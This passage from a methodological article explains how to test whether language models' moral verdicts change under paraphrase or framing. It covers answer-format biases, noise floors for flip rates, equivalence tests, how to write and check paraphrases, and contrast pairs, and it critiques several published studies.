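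Reasoning reduced some biases but not all. It brought Sonnet 4.5's total gap 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting almost removed the effect of position (from −0.13 to −0.02) but did not detectably change the effect of the answer word. GPT-5.4-mini's gap grew from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting, then fell to +0.11 at the high one. A model can also skip reasoning when it is turned on, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in 99.1% of its answers at the low setting.

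The number of prompts makes these results look more general than they are. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas, and repeating them gives a more precise estimate of how a model answers those 18 but doesn't show how it would answer others. Still, 139 of the 276 effects that Huang displays were statistically distinguishable from zero, whereas chance alone would produce about 14. Such biases are therefore clearly common in these models, even if the size of a particular one is uncertain.

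### Free-text answers as a check

Another way to avoid the problem is to remove the answer labels. Huang asked models to say in their own words what they would do, then had two other models classify each reply as favoring one option, favoring the other or making no clear commitment. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and never assigned a reply to opposite options.

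That is far better agreement than in the study of Reddit quarrels, where a model had to sort free-text advice into five verdicts. Huang's task was easier, with two options and instructions such as "You must decide." The high rate of commitment therefore doesn't show that models would take sides if a user only described the situation.

The free-text decisions also matched the ratings well, with a typical correlation across dilemmas of 0.87 (the maximum is 1). The average of the counterbalanced yes-or-no answers correlated equally well with the free text. This is good evidence that all three methods reflect something stable about a model's views. But a correlation mainly shows that a model ranks the dilemmas similarly under each method. The model could still favor breaking the rule more often in one format than in another, and "What would you do?" is still a different question from "How acceptable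 is it?"

Free text is therefore a useful check on a surprising result. If a model reverses its yes-or-no answer after a rewording but makes the same decision in free text both times, the answer format probably contributed to the reversal.

### What to hold fixed and what to counterbalance

For an ordinary paraphrase test, the evidence supports these choices:

| Feature | What to do |
|---|---|
| Earlier dilemmas | Leave them out: one dilemma per fresh session |
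| Order of facts in the story | Hold fixed |
| Moral term, including "morally" | Hold fixed |
| Task (rating, choosing or matching) | Hold fixed |
| Polarity of the question | Counterbalance |
| Order of the answers | Counterbalance |
| Meaning of the answer labels | Counterbalance |

The moral term and the task belong in the first group because changing either one changes what the verdict is about. Reversing the order of facts often leaves the case unchanged, but it can also suggest a different sequence of events, so it is safer to test order separately.

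A polarity test needs questions that are actual opposites. If a model thinks that Mara may either open the gate or leave it shut, it should answer yes both to "Is it permissible to open the gate?" and to "Is it permissible to leave it shut?", so two yes answers don't show a bias. The opposite of the first question is "Is it impermissible to open the gate?" Huang's results for GPT-5.6 Luna depended on how the question was reversed, so it also makes sense to try more than one pair of opposites before drawing conclusions about a model.

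Each paraphrase of the flood story needs eight prompts to cover every combination of two polarities, two answer orders and two meanings for the labels. The tester should compare paraphrases only in the same format, so that the effect of a label change isn't mistaken for an effect of the story's wording. If eight prompts are too many, using one format throughout keeps the comparison fair, but a strong preference for one answer could then hide real changes in the model's opinion.

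The average over the eight formats can also mislead if the tester reports it alone. A model that always gives the negative answer would oppose opening the gate in half of the prompts and support it in the other half, and so average 50%. A model with no clear leaning either way might also average 50%, but its answers would be split within every format. To tell the two apart, the tester has to report how much the formats differ as well as the average.

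## Separating a wording effect from random variation

A language model may change its answer to Mara's case even when the wording stays the same. To find out whether a rewording had an effect, a tester therefore has to give the model each wording several times and work out how often its answer would change by chance alone.

### How much of a flip rate is chance

Suppose a tester gives a model a "save" wording and a "kill" wording of the flood story, always in fresh sessions, so that no answer depends on another. The model says yes to the "save" wording with probability p₁ and to the "kill" wording with probability p₂. If the tester takes one answer to each, the verdicts differ when the model says yes then no, or no then yes. The flip rate between the wordings is therefore

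p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Two answers to the same wording can also differ in either of these ways, but both now have the same probability p of being yes. The flip rate is then

2p(1 − p)

This is the noise floor for that wording. The average of the two noise floors is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), and subtracting it from the flip rate between the wordings leaves

p₁² − 2p₁p₂ + p₂² = (p₁ − p₂)²

So the excess over the noise floor depends only on how far the wording moves the model. Here is the calculation for a model that says yes 90% of the time to "save" and 20% of the time to "kill":

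| Comparison | Calculation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Save" with "kill" | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.74 |
| "Save" with "save" | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.18 |
| "Kill" with "kill" | 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.32 |

Subtracting the average noise floor of 0.25 from the observed 0.74 leaves 0.49 as the effect of wording. About a third of the flips would have happened without any change of wording.

A flip rate alone can overstate a wording effect. A model that says yes half the time to both wordings has a flip rate of 50%, even though the wording has no effect. Subtracting the average noise floor corrects for this, but it leaves the square of the change in the yes rate, which makes moderate effects look tiny. If a rewording moves a model from 60% yes to 50%, the flip rate is 50% and the average noise floor is 49%, so a shift of 10 percentage points appears as a difference of only one. It is therefore worth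 reporting the share of yes answers for each wording as well as the flip rate.

An average excess of four points across 100 dilemmas could mean that the wording moved the model by 20 points in every dilemma, or that it completely reversed the verdict in four and had no effect in the rest. If only four dilemmas are responsible, the tester should reread those pairs, because the rewrite may have changed the case.

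When there are more than two possible verdicts, as in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of quarrels, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences in each verdict's share between the two wordings.

To estimate these rates, the tester could give the model each wording 20 times and compare every answer with every other answer. Suppose the model says yes 18 times to "save" and four times to "kill". Then 296 of the 400 pairs across wordings differ (74%), as do 36 of the 190 "save" pairs (19%) and 64 of the 190 "kill" pairs (34%). The rate across wordings is about 48 points higher than the average of the two rates within wordings. This is slightly below the formula's 49 because counting pairs corrects for chance, which tends to push two observed percentages apart.

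A shuffling test checks whether chance could plausibly have produced an excess this large. The tester randomly splits the 40 answers into two groups of 20 and calculates the excess again, repeating this several thousand times. If the wording makes no difference, the real split should look like the random ones. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an excess at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

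Repeated runs of the same wording must use the same settings and answer format as the main comparison. At a temperature of zero, the model will almost always repeat its answer even if it barely prefers it, so sampling at a higher temperature better shows how much the wording shifts the model's preference.

### What group results imply about individuals

Psychologists can't put the same question to a person 20 times in fresh sessions, so most give each person one wording and compare groups. Demaree-Cotton treats the difference between groups as the chance that the wording, or some other irrelevant feature of the presentation, determined a given person's verdict.

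One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Among participants who read a version with a stranger as the buyer before a version with a friend, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. Among those who read about the friend first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concludes that there is a 22% chance that the order decided a person's answer.

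McDonald and colleagues reject this method. They argue that a difference between groups doesn't measure the chance that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame, and that it hides differences between people and between kinds of intuition.

A little algebra shows how much the group results do reveal. Suppose for now that each person has a fixed answer to each wording. Let a be the share of people who would say yes to both wordings, b the share who would say yes only to "save", and c the share who would say yes only to "kill". Everyone else would say no to both. If p₁ and p₂ are now the shares of people who say yes in each group, then

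p₁ = a + b and p₂ = a + c

The experiment measures p₁ and p₂, but the share who would switch is b + c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b − c = p₁ − p₂, so b + c is at least as large as the difference between the groups. It equals that difference only if nobody moves against the trend. Adding the equations gives p₁ + p₂ = 2a + b + c, so b + c can't exceed p₁ + p₂. The same reasoning about the no answers shows that it can't exceed 2 − p₁ − p₂ either. In short,

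|p₁ − p₂| ≤ share who would switch ≤ the smaller of p₁ + p₂ and 2 − p₁ − p₂

For Nick's lie, the results imply that order decided the answers of between 22% and 46% of people, apart from sampling error. Because 22% is a minimum, McDonald and colleagues are right that it isn't the chance that order decided a person's answer. Demaree-Cotton's overall estimate of about one in five is also a minimum, so it makes moral intuitions look as stable as the data allow. But the true figure may not be much higher, and in this example at least 54% of people would have given the same answer in either order.

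This range matters for her dispute with Sinnott-Armstrong, who suggests that a 45% probability of error is enough to make a belief unjustified. The range runs from well below that threshold, at 22%, to just above it, at 46%. However, people whose answers depend on the order need to be wrong in only one of the two orders. If half of all people saw each order and 46% would switch, the guaranteed minimum error rate would be only 23%.

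Group results also can't show how susceptibility is distributed across people. A 22-point gap could arise because 22% of people always follow the frame and everyone else ignores it, or because the frame raises everyone's probability of saying yes by 22 points. In the second case, nobody has a fixed answer under either frame, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a particular person's verdict to have depended on the frame.

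### How often people change their own verdicts

Within-subjects experiments avoid part of this problem by counting the people who change their verdict when a case is reworded. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) studied four kinds of framing and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. But people may also give different verdicts when they judge a case twice in the same wording, so the count needs to be compared with how often that happens.

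Their later retest study supplies one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people in the UK and US whether somebody should sacrifice one person to save others in six dilemmas, on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). The only change between sessions was the names of the characters, which made it harder to recognize the stories. These are the average results across the six dilemmas:

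| Change after about a week | First to second session (288 people) | Second to third session (241 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of rating | 49% | 43% |
| From one side of the midpoint to the other | 14% | 12% |
| Onto or off the midpoint | 11% | 9% |

The noise floor here is 14% if only complete reversals count, but 25% if "neither" counts as a verdict. It also depends on the dilemma. Only 8% reversed their verdict about killing a patient for his organs, compared with 20% for redirecting poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one, a dilemma very similar to Mara's.

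The reversals averaged 3.6 points on the seven-point scale, so they were not just small shifts around the midpoint. They were also spread across many participants. Just over half reversed at least one verdict between the first two sessions, and most of these reversed only one or two.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs that people had changed their minds for a reason. Only about 19% of the reversals came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about a story or discussing it. People who had reversed a verdict once were also more likely to reverse it again the following week. Random variation would produce this pattern, because someone who is close to evenly split will keep switching. Some of the variation may also come from careless answers, in which case people's real moral views are more stable than these figures suggest.

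A better experiment on wording would combine the two designs. Some participants would read the "save" version of Mara's story twice, others would read the "kill" version twice, and the rest would read one of each. If 14% reversed their verdict when the wording stayed the same and 20% when it changed, the change in wording would account for the six-point difference. A study that reported only the 20% would greatly exaggerate the effect of wording.

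The lack of such a baseline makes some figures hard to interpret. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, and 62% of the pairs initially received two different ratings. In the retest study, 49% of ratings changed even though the text was virtually the same. The average gap within a pair was about a fifth of the scale's range, compared with about a sixth in the retest study. Much of the 62% could therefore be ordinary variation, but the cases and the timing differed between the studies, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

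Random variation can't explain everything in that experiment, though. When participants judged the cases again, the average inconsistency score for all five pairs fell from 5.2 to 3.2 out of 25. If only chance were involved, the pairs that became consistent would have been offset by others that became inconsistent, and the average would have stayed roughly the same.

Retest results also help to explain a puzzling pair of numbers in the meta-analysis of gain-loss framing. McDonald and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.50 in experiments that compared groups and 0.67 in experiments that compared people with themselves. They warn against concluding that framing has more effect within subjects, because the two versions of d use different yardsticks. A between-subjects d divides the shift by the spread of people's ratings, while the within-subjects d divides it by the spread of people's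 changes. If ratings are equally spread under both wordings and have a correlation of r, then

within-subjects d = between-subjects d / √(2(1 − r))

If the correlation r is 0.72, a d of 0.50 becomes 0.67. The correlations between sessions in the retest study were 0.66 and 0.74, so 0.72 is plausible. The same average shift in people's ratings could therefore have produced both effect sizes.

### Why ten pairs of paraphrases settle little

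Madur's comparison of five models is a good example of a reassuring result from too few pairs. Each model judged ten pairs of paraphrases with its reasoning step off and again with it on (for Gemini 3 Flash, "off" meant minimal reasoning):

| Model | Matching pairs, reasoning off | Matching pairs, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 | 9 |
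| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 9 |

Madur tested the hypothesis that rewording causes a non-trivial number of flips, and lists it as "rejected". The results don't justify rejecting it, because a model with a true flip rate of 20% would still match on at least nine of ten pairs about 38% of the time. Madur acknowledges, though, that the margin of error is wide.

Six flips in 100 comparisons would have a margin of about five points if the comparisons were independent, but every model judged the same ten pairs. If those pairs happened to be easy, all five models would rarely flip. In Madur's full set of 100 scenarios, the five models gave the same verdict on 79 with reasoning off, so many of the dilemmas probably were easy for them. The results are decent evidence that models rarely flip on these ten pairs, but weak evidence about other dilemmas.

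The few flips that did occur may not be due to wording either. Madur sampled three answers per scenario, and in the least stable configuration, the verdict varied in seven of 100 scenarios. When three yes-or-no answers aren't unanimous, two of the three pairs of answers differ, so two answers to the same scenario would differ just under 5% of the time. At that rate, a tester who compared single answers across ten pairs of wordings would see at least one flip more than a third of the time, even if wording had no effect.

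More pairs improve matters, but slowly:

| Number of pairs | Margin of error if 10% flip | Highest flip rate consistent with no flips at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±19 points | 26% |
| 100 | ±6 points | 3% |
| 400 | ±3 points | 0.7% |

The table assumes that the pairs come from different dilemmas. Testing a model 40 times on each of the same ten pairs would measure its reaction to those ten precisely, but wouldn't make them more representative.

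### Showing that a rewording has no important effect

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. A non-significant difference may mean that the wording has no effect, or that the study was too small to detect its effect. A tester who wants a non-significant result can easily get one by collecting very little data.

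McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference in framing effects between scenarios with and without lives at stake (p = 0.154). They infer that framing effects are "still as prominent" when nobody's life is at risk. This doesn't follow, because only 25 results came from such scenarios, compared with 214 from the others, and that may have been too few to detect a real difference.

*Fallible but improvable* reports a similar result more carefully. Participants' inconsistency fell by 38% when they saw both cases of a pair together, and by 48% when they also had to assess their own consistency first. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.069), and the researchers say only that they found no strong evidence of a further benefit. This doesn't show that the extra prompt has no effect, since the best estimate is still a further reduction of ten percentage points.

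To show that two wordings have nearly the same effect, a tester needs an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, the tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the margin is 10 percentage points, the tester starts by assuming that the wordings differ by at least 10 points, rather than not at all as in the usual test, and checks whether the data rule this out. To do this, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies between −10 and +10 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test consists of two checks, one at each end, and each allows a 5% risk of error.

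These are invented results for two wordings of Mara's story:

| Answers per wording | Yes to each wording | 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% and 55% | −6 to 16 points | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 60% and 59% | −3 to 5 points | Equivalent within the margin |
| 1,000 | 60% and 55% | 1 to 9 points | A real effect, but within the margin |
| 1,000 | 60% and 45% | 11 to 19 points | An effect larger than the margin |

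With 100 answers per wording, the five-point difference isn't significant, but a 15-point effect is still possible. With 1,000, the same difference is significant and the wordings still pass the equivalence test, because an effect can be real but too small to matter.

Showing that two wordings are equivalent takes more data than many testers might expect. If about half of a model's answers to each wording are yes, the tester needs about 430 answers per wording to have an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. Halving the margin to five points roughly quadruples that number.

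The tester must choose the margin based on the test's purpose. A 10-point shift may not matter in a survey of models' general tendencies, but it would matter in a system that advises thousands of people about medical decisions. The tester should also set the margin for the share of yes answers rather than for the flip rate because, by the squared formula, a rule that allows 10 points of excess flips would allow a 32-point shift in the share of yes answers in every dilemma.

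A model can pass the test on average even when it fails badly on individual dilemmas. If a rewording makes a model 30 points more likely to say yes in half of the dilemmas and 30 points less likely in the other half, the average difference is zero. The excess flip rate would still be nine points, because it depends on the square of each difference, so opposite shifts don't cancel out. A tester who reports an average difference close to zero should therefore check the excess flip rate too.

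## Writing and checking a set of paraphrases

Statistics can show that a model answers two wordings differently, but not whether the wordings present the same case. The tester has to settle that before collecting any answers. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. List the facts of the original: the people, who can act, the options, what happens by default, and every number and probability.
2. Lock the features known to move verdicts, so that they are the same in every version.
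3. Reword only the rest.
4. Give each version to readers who don't know the purpose of the test. Have them write down the facts and anything else they assumed.
5. Revise or reject any version whose readers come away with a different case.

### The fact list

Listing the facts often reveals gaps in the original. The short version of Mara's story doesn't state that the five will survive if she opens the gate, or that she knows what will happen. A paraphrase writer could easily supply either fact without noticing, so it is better to start from a fuller text:

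"Five people are in a tunnel, one person is in a side tunnel, and a flood is coming. Mara, the engineer, has only two options and knows what each will do. If she leaves the gate shut, the five will drown and the one will live. If she opens it, the water will run into the side tunnel instead, so the one will drown and the five will live. Should she open the gate?"

| Item | Facts |
|---|---|
| People at risk | Five in the main tunnel, one in the side tunnel |
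| Agent | Mara, the engineer, who knows the outcomes |
| Options | Open the gate or leave it shut, and nothing else |
| Default | The gate is shut |
| Outcome if shut | Five drown and one lives, for certain |
| Outcome if opened | One drowns and five live, for certain |
| Left open | Why the people are there, whether they accepted a risk, who is responsible for them |

The last row matters as much as the others, because a paraphrase can also change the case by filling one of these gaps.

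The locked features in this story are the words "drown" and "live" (not "kill" and "save"), Mara as the subject of the sentences about the gate, the order of the outcomes, the gate's starting position, the third-person narrator, and the final question with its answer format. A simple program can check that the locked phrases appear word for word in every version. Huang locked entire stories and used a hash, a short code computed from a text, to confirm that every prompt about a given dilemma contained the same story. Huang rewrote only one story, to turn a default into an active decision, and was right not to compare it with a human result, because the edit changed the case.

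Once the tester has held all this constant, little is left to reword. A neutral version of Mara's story might begin, "There are five people in a tunnel and one person in a side tunnel, and floodwater is on its way," and then differ from the baseline in only a few more words.

### Eight candidate rewordings

| Baseline | Candidate | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a flood is coming" | "floodwater is on its way" | Neutral | The danger is the same and just as certain |
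| "the water will run into the side tunnel" | "the water will flow into the side tunnel" | Neutral | Both verbs describe the same movement |
| "If she leaves the gate shut" | "If she does nothing" | Cue-changing | The option is the same, but the wording stresses inaction |
| "the five will live" | "she will save the five" | Cue-changing | The same people live, but Mara now gets credit for a rescue |
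| "Mara, the engineer" | "Mara, the engineer on duty" | Case-changing | She may now have a special responsibility for the people in the tunnels |
| "the one will drown" | "the water will trap the one" | Case-changing | The death is no longer certain |
| "a side tunnel" | "a maintenance tunnel" | Probably case-changing | The person there now sounds like a worker who accepted some risk |
| "Should she open the gate?" | "Would it be all right for her to open the gate?" | Changes the question | Someone who thinks opening it is optional could answer no to the first and yes to the second |

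Only the first two belong in an ordinary paraphrase set. The problem with the maintenance tunnel is easy to miss, because a writer who wants variety will see it as a more specific name for the same place. Whether it changes the case depends on what people infer from it, and the best way to find out is to ask them.

### What blind readers can catch

Each reader should see only one version, because a second would reveal what the tester is comparing. The questions should be open, such as "Who are the people in the tunnels?" and "What else did you assume?" Asking "Is the person in the side tunnel a worker?" would suggest that idea to the reader.

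Another group has to read the baseline, because some people will imagine a worker in any tunnel. The wording "maintenance tunnel" is a problem only if more of its readers imagine a worker than readers of the baseline do.

A small panel can miss an extra inference that a wording produces. If 20% of readers make the inference, the chance that nobody on the panel makes it is 33% with five readers and 11% with ten. Confirming a difference between two versions takes many more readers. If 5% of readers infer a worker from the baseline and 20% from the rewrite, the tester needs about 75 readers per version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A tester who can't recruit that many can still reject a rewrite when a single reader reports an inference that seems natural and relevant.

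Readers can't report a difference that depends on knowledge they lack, such as which kind of engineer is responsible for a gate, so technical stories also need an expert reader. Readers are also unlikely to notice a change in layout that affects only models.

The tester should make these decisions before seeing any of the model's answers. Rereading only the pairs that produced different verdicts and discarding the faulty ones can only lower the flip rate, because faulty pairs that got matching verdicts stay in. A fairer audit mixes in an equal number of pairs that didn't flip, without telling the reviewer which are which.

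### How researchers have made and checked paraphrases

An early approach kept the text of each scenario fixed and varied only the question. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice, with 1,367 short scenarios. They wrote three forms of the question by hand, listed the two possible actions in both orders, and averaged the answers over all six combinations. Annotators checked whether the scenarios meant to be easy had a clearly better action, and which moral rules the actions broke.

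This design can't change the story by accident, but it also can't detect whether a model is sensitive to how the story is told. A changed answer also doesn't always mean that a model's moral view is unstable. Some of the smallest models gave different answers to different question forms, and Scherrer and colleagues suspect this was because two of the forms were more common in training than the third.

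For SaGE, Bonagiri and colleagues took 10,000 moral questions and told Vicuna-13b, a small open model, to write five paraphrases of each without changing the meaning. They kept paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on ParaScore, an automatic measure that rewards similar meaning and different words. They acknowledge that nobody fully monitored the results. Their human annotators compared only pairs of answers, so that check supports their method of scoring answers but doesn't test the paraphrases.

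One question in the collection they drew on is "When is it worth it to fight a losing battle?" The paraphrase "Is it ever worth fighting a losing battle?" would keep the topic but change the question from which circumstances make it worthwhile to whether any do. A model can therefore answer the two differently without contradicting itself.

Such errors could also explain one of the SaGE results. Models became less consistent at higher temperatures when they answered an identical question five times, but temperature made almost no difference when they answered five paraphrases. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is intrinsic to the models. However, if some of the paraphrases changed the question's meaning, the answers would differ at any temperature.

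More recent studies have had people check the rewrites, with mixed success. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit, the two checkers who had found unintended changes in 19 and 8 of the 100 rewrites disagreed about 25 of them. If both flagged x rewrites, then

19 + 8 − 2x = 25

and x is 1. Two people who flagged 19 and 8 rewrites at random would be expected to agree on one or two. The checker who flagged 19 nevertheless gave 99 of the 100 an overall pass.

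van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute their low agreement scores to a known quirk of the statistic, which can be low when nearly all the answers are the same. That may be true of some of their other questions, but it doesn't explain an overlap of one. The likelier problem is that "unintended changes" is too vague. With a fact list, both checkers would have been looking for the same things.

Human checks can also leave out the crucial question of whether the facts stayed the same. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 1,194 scenarios to stress different values, such as security or achievement, for a total of 4,941. Two annotators rated 202 of the rewrites on four criteria, such as believability and repeated information, but none of the criteria covered changes to the facts.

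The rewritten scenarios may often differ in meaning from the originals. In an example that Rakshit and colleagues gave GPT-4o to imitate, an AI system's prediction of a failed corn crop becomes a person's question about whether to warn stores "even if it crashes prices". The rewrite adds a decision and a harm that could follow from it. This matters little for their study, which compares the values a model says it holds with its advice on the same scenario, but it would invalidate a paraphrase test that reused their scenarios.

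*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAGILE, a benchmark that retells dilemmas and other decisions with a different value, time horizon or degree of vividness. A language model scored each retelling from 1 to 5 for how well it preserved the facts, and three human annotators scored a sample. Average scores from both the model and the annotators were above 4.4.

Yet some of the retellings the researchers present as perfect alter the facts. In a dilemma about how to spend public money, "immediate needs" became "enduring needs". In another, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". The retelling made the disaster certain and called the sacrifice the only action that would prevent it. The scoring instructions probably contributed, because they allowed shifts of emphasis and the addition or removal of one or two peripheral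 details.

Three small models changed between 36% and 47% of their decisions when a scenario was retold to stress a value, compared with 18% to 22% when it was only paraphrased by translating it into another language and back. The plain paraphrases are a good baseline because they show how often ordinary rewording changes decisions. But some of the difference may come from changed facts. The retellings also always favored the option that the model had first rejected, so they measure how much deliberate pressure can change a model's decisions, not how often everyday differences in wording do.

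Another check is to compare people's moral ratings of the texts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for stories that a model had written to resemble an existing set. On a five-point scale of wrongness, people gave the originals an average of 3.45 and the new stories 3.31, a difference that was not significant. However, the averages could be similar even if ratings of individual stories shifted widely in opposite directions, and two stories can be equally wrong for different reasons. The check has a further drawback for paraphrases, because keeping only wordings that people rate alike removes any wording effect that people share.

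### Why similarity scores are not enough

A tester can score thousands of paraphrases automatically. When Sauter and Schirmer rewrote their base dilemmas in more neutral terms, they compared each rewrite with its original using sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The average similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.27 for a random baseline. They take this as confirmation that the rewriting preserved the meaning. The scores show that the rewrites stayed on topic, but changing a single word can reverse a moral judgment without changing the topic.

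Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made changes of exactly this kind. They took 30 descriptions of behavior from earlier psychology studies and altered a few words or letters so that the meaning changed. A total of 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both. These are some of the average ratings:

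| Behavior | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard | "to shame him" became "to shave him" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" became "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Trying to win a marathon | "took a shortcut" became "ran" | −2.51 to 1.22 | −3.80 to −3.90 |
| Setting traps in the neighborhood | "stray cats" became "rats" | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

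Across all 30 descriptions, people's average ratings changed by 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama 3.1's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. Some of the altered descriptions were odd, such as one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, and people may not have known how to interpret them. But the description of running in a marathon was not odd, and GPT-4o-mini condemned it as strongly as cheating.

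Relying on a similarity score could lead to the same mistake. The two versions of the sentence about the beard share 12 of their 13 words, so a standard score, the cosine similarity of their word counts, is 12/13, or 0.92. The same formula gives only 0.22 for "a flood is coming" and "floodwater is on its way", which mean the same thing. Embeddings handle synonyms much better, but Schröder and colleagues note that language models have often treated opposites such as "good" and "bad" as very similar, though larger models do so less.

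Similarity scores are still useful for finding rewrites that are missing a paragraph or have changed the subject. A better automatic check is to have a language model answer the questions in the fact list from each version, then compare the answers. That model should come from a different company than the model being tested. If both models miss the difference between "shame" and "shave", the checker will approve the pair and the tested model will appear consistent.

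### Pairs that ought to get different verdicts

The ratings in that study also show why paraphrases alone make a poor test. A model that barely responds when the meaning changes will probably respond even less when only the wording changes. GPT-4o-mini could have done very well on a paraphrase test by overlooking small changes in the text. All four models are now well behind the best ones. The best models may read more carefully, but a tester can't assume that.

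The remedy is to add contrast pairs, which look like paraphrases but should get different verdicts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 73 pairs of this general type to find the parts of a model involved in moral judgments. One pair compares lying "to save innocent lives" with lying "to save your public face", and some others differ by a single word.

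Mara's story needs a contrast in each direction, because a model that already favors opening the gate can't show that it noticed another reason to do so:

- Change "one person is in a side tunnel" to "one rat is in a side tunnel". Mara should now open the gate.
- Change "five people are in a tunnel" to "five rats are in a tunnel". Mara should now leave it shut.

In a contrast pair, the altered fact must change the verdict on all or nearly all serious moral views. This rule is stricter than the one for paraphrases, where an altered fact is a problem if it matters on even one such view. Changing "five people" to "fifty people" is not enough for a contrast pair, because someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may also refuse to kill one to save fifty.

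If a model gives the same verdict to both versions of a contrast pair, the tester can ask a factual question in a fresh session, such as "How many people will drown if Mara opens the gate?" A wrong answer suggests that the model misread the story, while a right answer suggests that it gave the fact no weight.

### Three policies for cue-changing edits

A tester can exclude cue-changing edits such as "she will save the five", counterbalance them or report them as a separate framing test.

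Excluding paraphrases that add a hint or shift the emphasis makes the result easy to interpret, because neither change could justify a wording effect. The set also takes little effort to write and check.

But models ought to be consistent even where people aren't, so a tester shouldn't exclude every edit that sways people. Physicians reversed their choices in the disease problem when the text described deaths instead of survivors. A model that did the same could still get a perfect score on a test without gain-loss edits, yet give different advice to patients who described the same odds differently. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* relies on a similar principle, that a model whose answers shift substantially after morally irrelevant changes is responding to features it should ignore. Excluding these edits would also make the test easier whenever psychologists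 discovered another wording effect in people.

There is good reason to examine each cue, because some may carry information that a model is right to respond to. Defenders of exclusion can raise this possibility, but it doesn't justify excluding every cue. A model needs a reason to answer differently, and the fact that a cue sways people isn't one. Where a cue might hint at a relevant fact, the tester can state that fact in both versions and check whether the model's answers still differ.

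A tester who wants to know which way a model leans can counterbalance cues, as Scherrer and colleagues did with their question forms, so that no single wording decides the result. But the average depends on which forms the tester includes and how the tester weights them, and Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that other choices could lead to other conclusions. Averaging can also hide a wording effect, just as averaging over answer formats can hide a bias. Some cues, such as "Mara's victim", have no natural opposite to balance them.

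A separate framing test keeps the cue-changing edits and reports a flip rate for each kind. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva come close to this by separating edits that should preserve a dilemma from persuasive additions that might reasonably change a verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) studies only cues, adding emotionally charged context that is not supposed to introduce any morally relevant fact. A separate framing test takes extra work because each cue needs its own pairs and its own check that the facts are unchanged, and FRAGILE shows how easily that check can fail.

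The separate framing test seems the best of the three for testing consistency, provided that its results stay out of the main flip rate. In Mara's case, the neutral rewordings would supply the main figure, while "If she does nothing" and "she will save the five" would each get a separate figure. Counterbalancing would still handle the answer order and labels. Readers could then count flips on the "save" wording against the model, or leave them out if they consider the word a fair hint.
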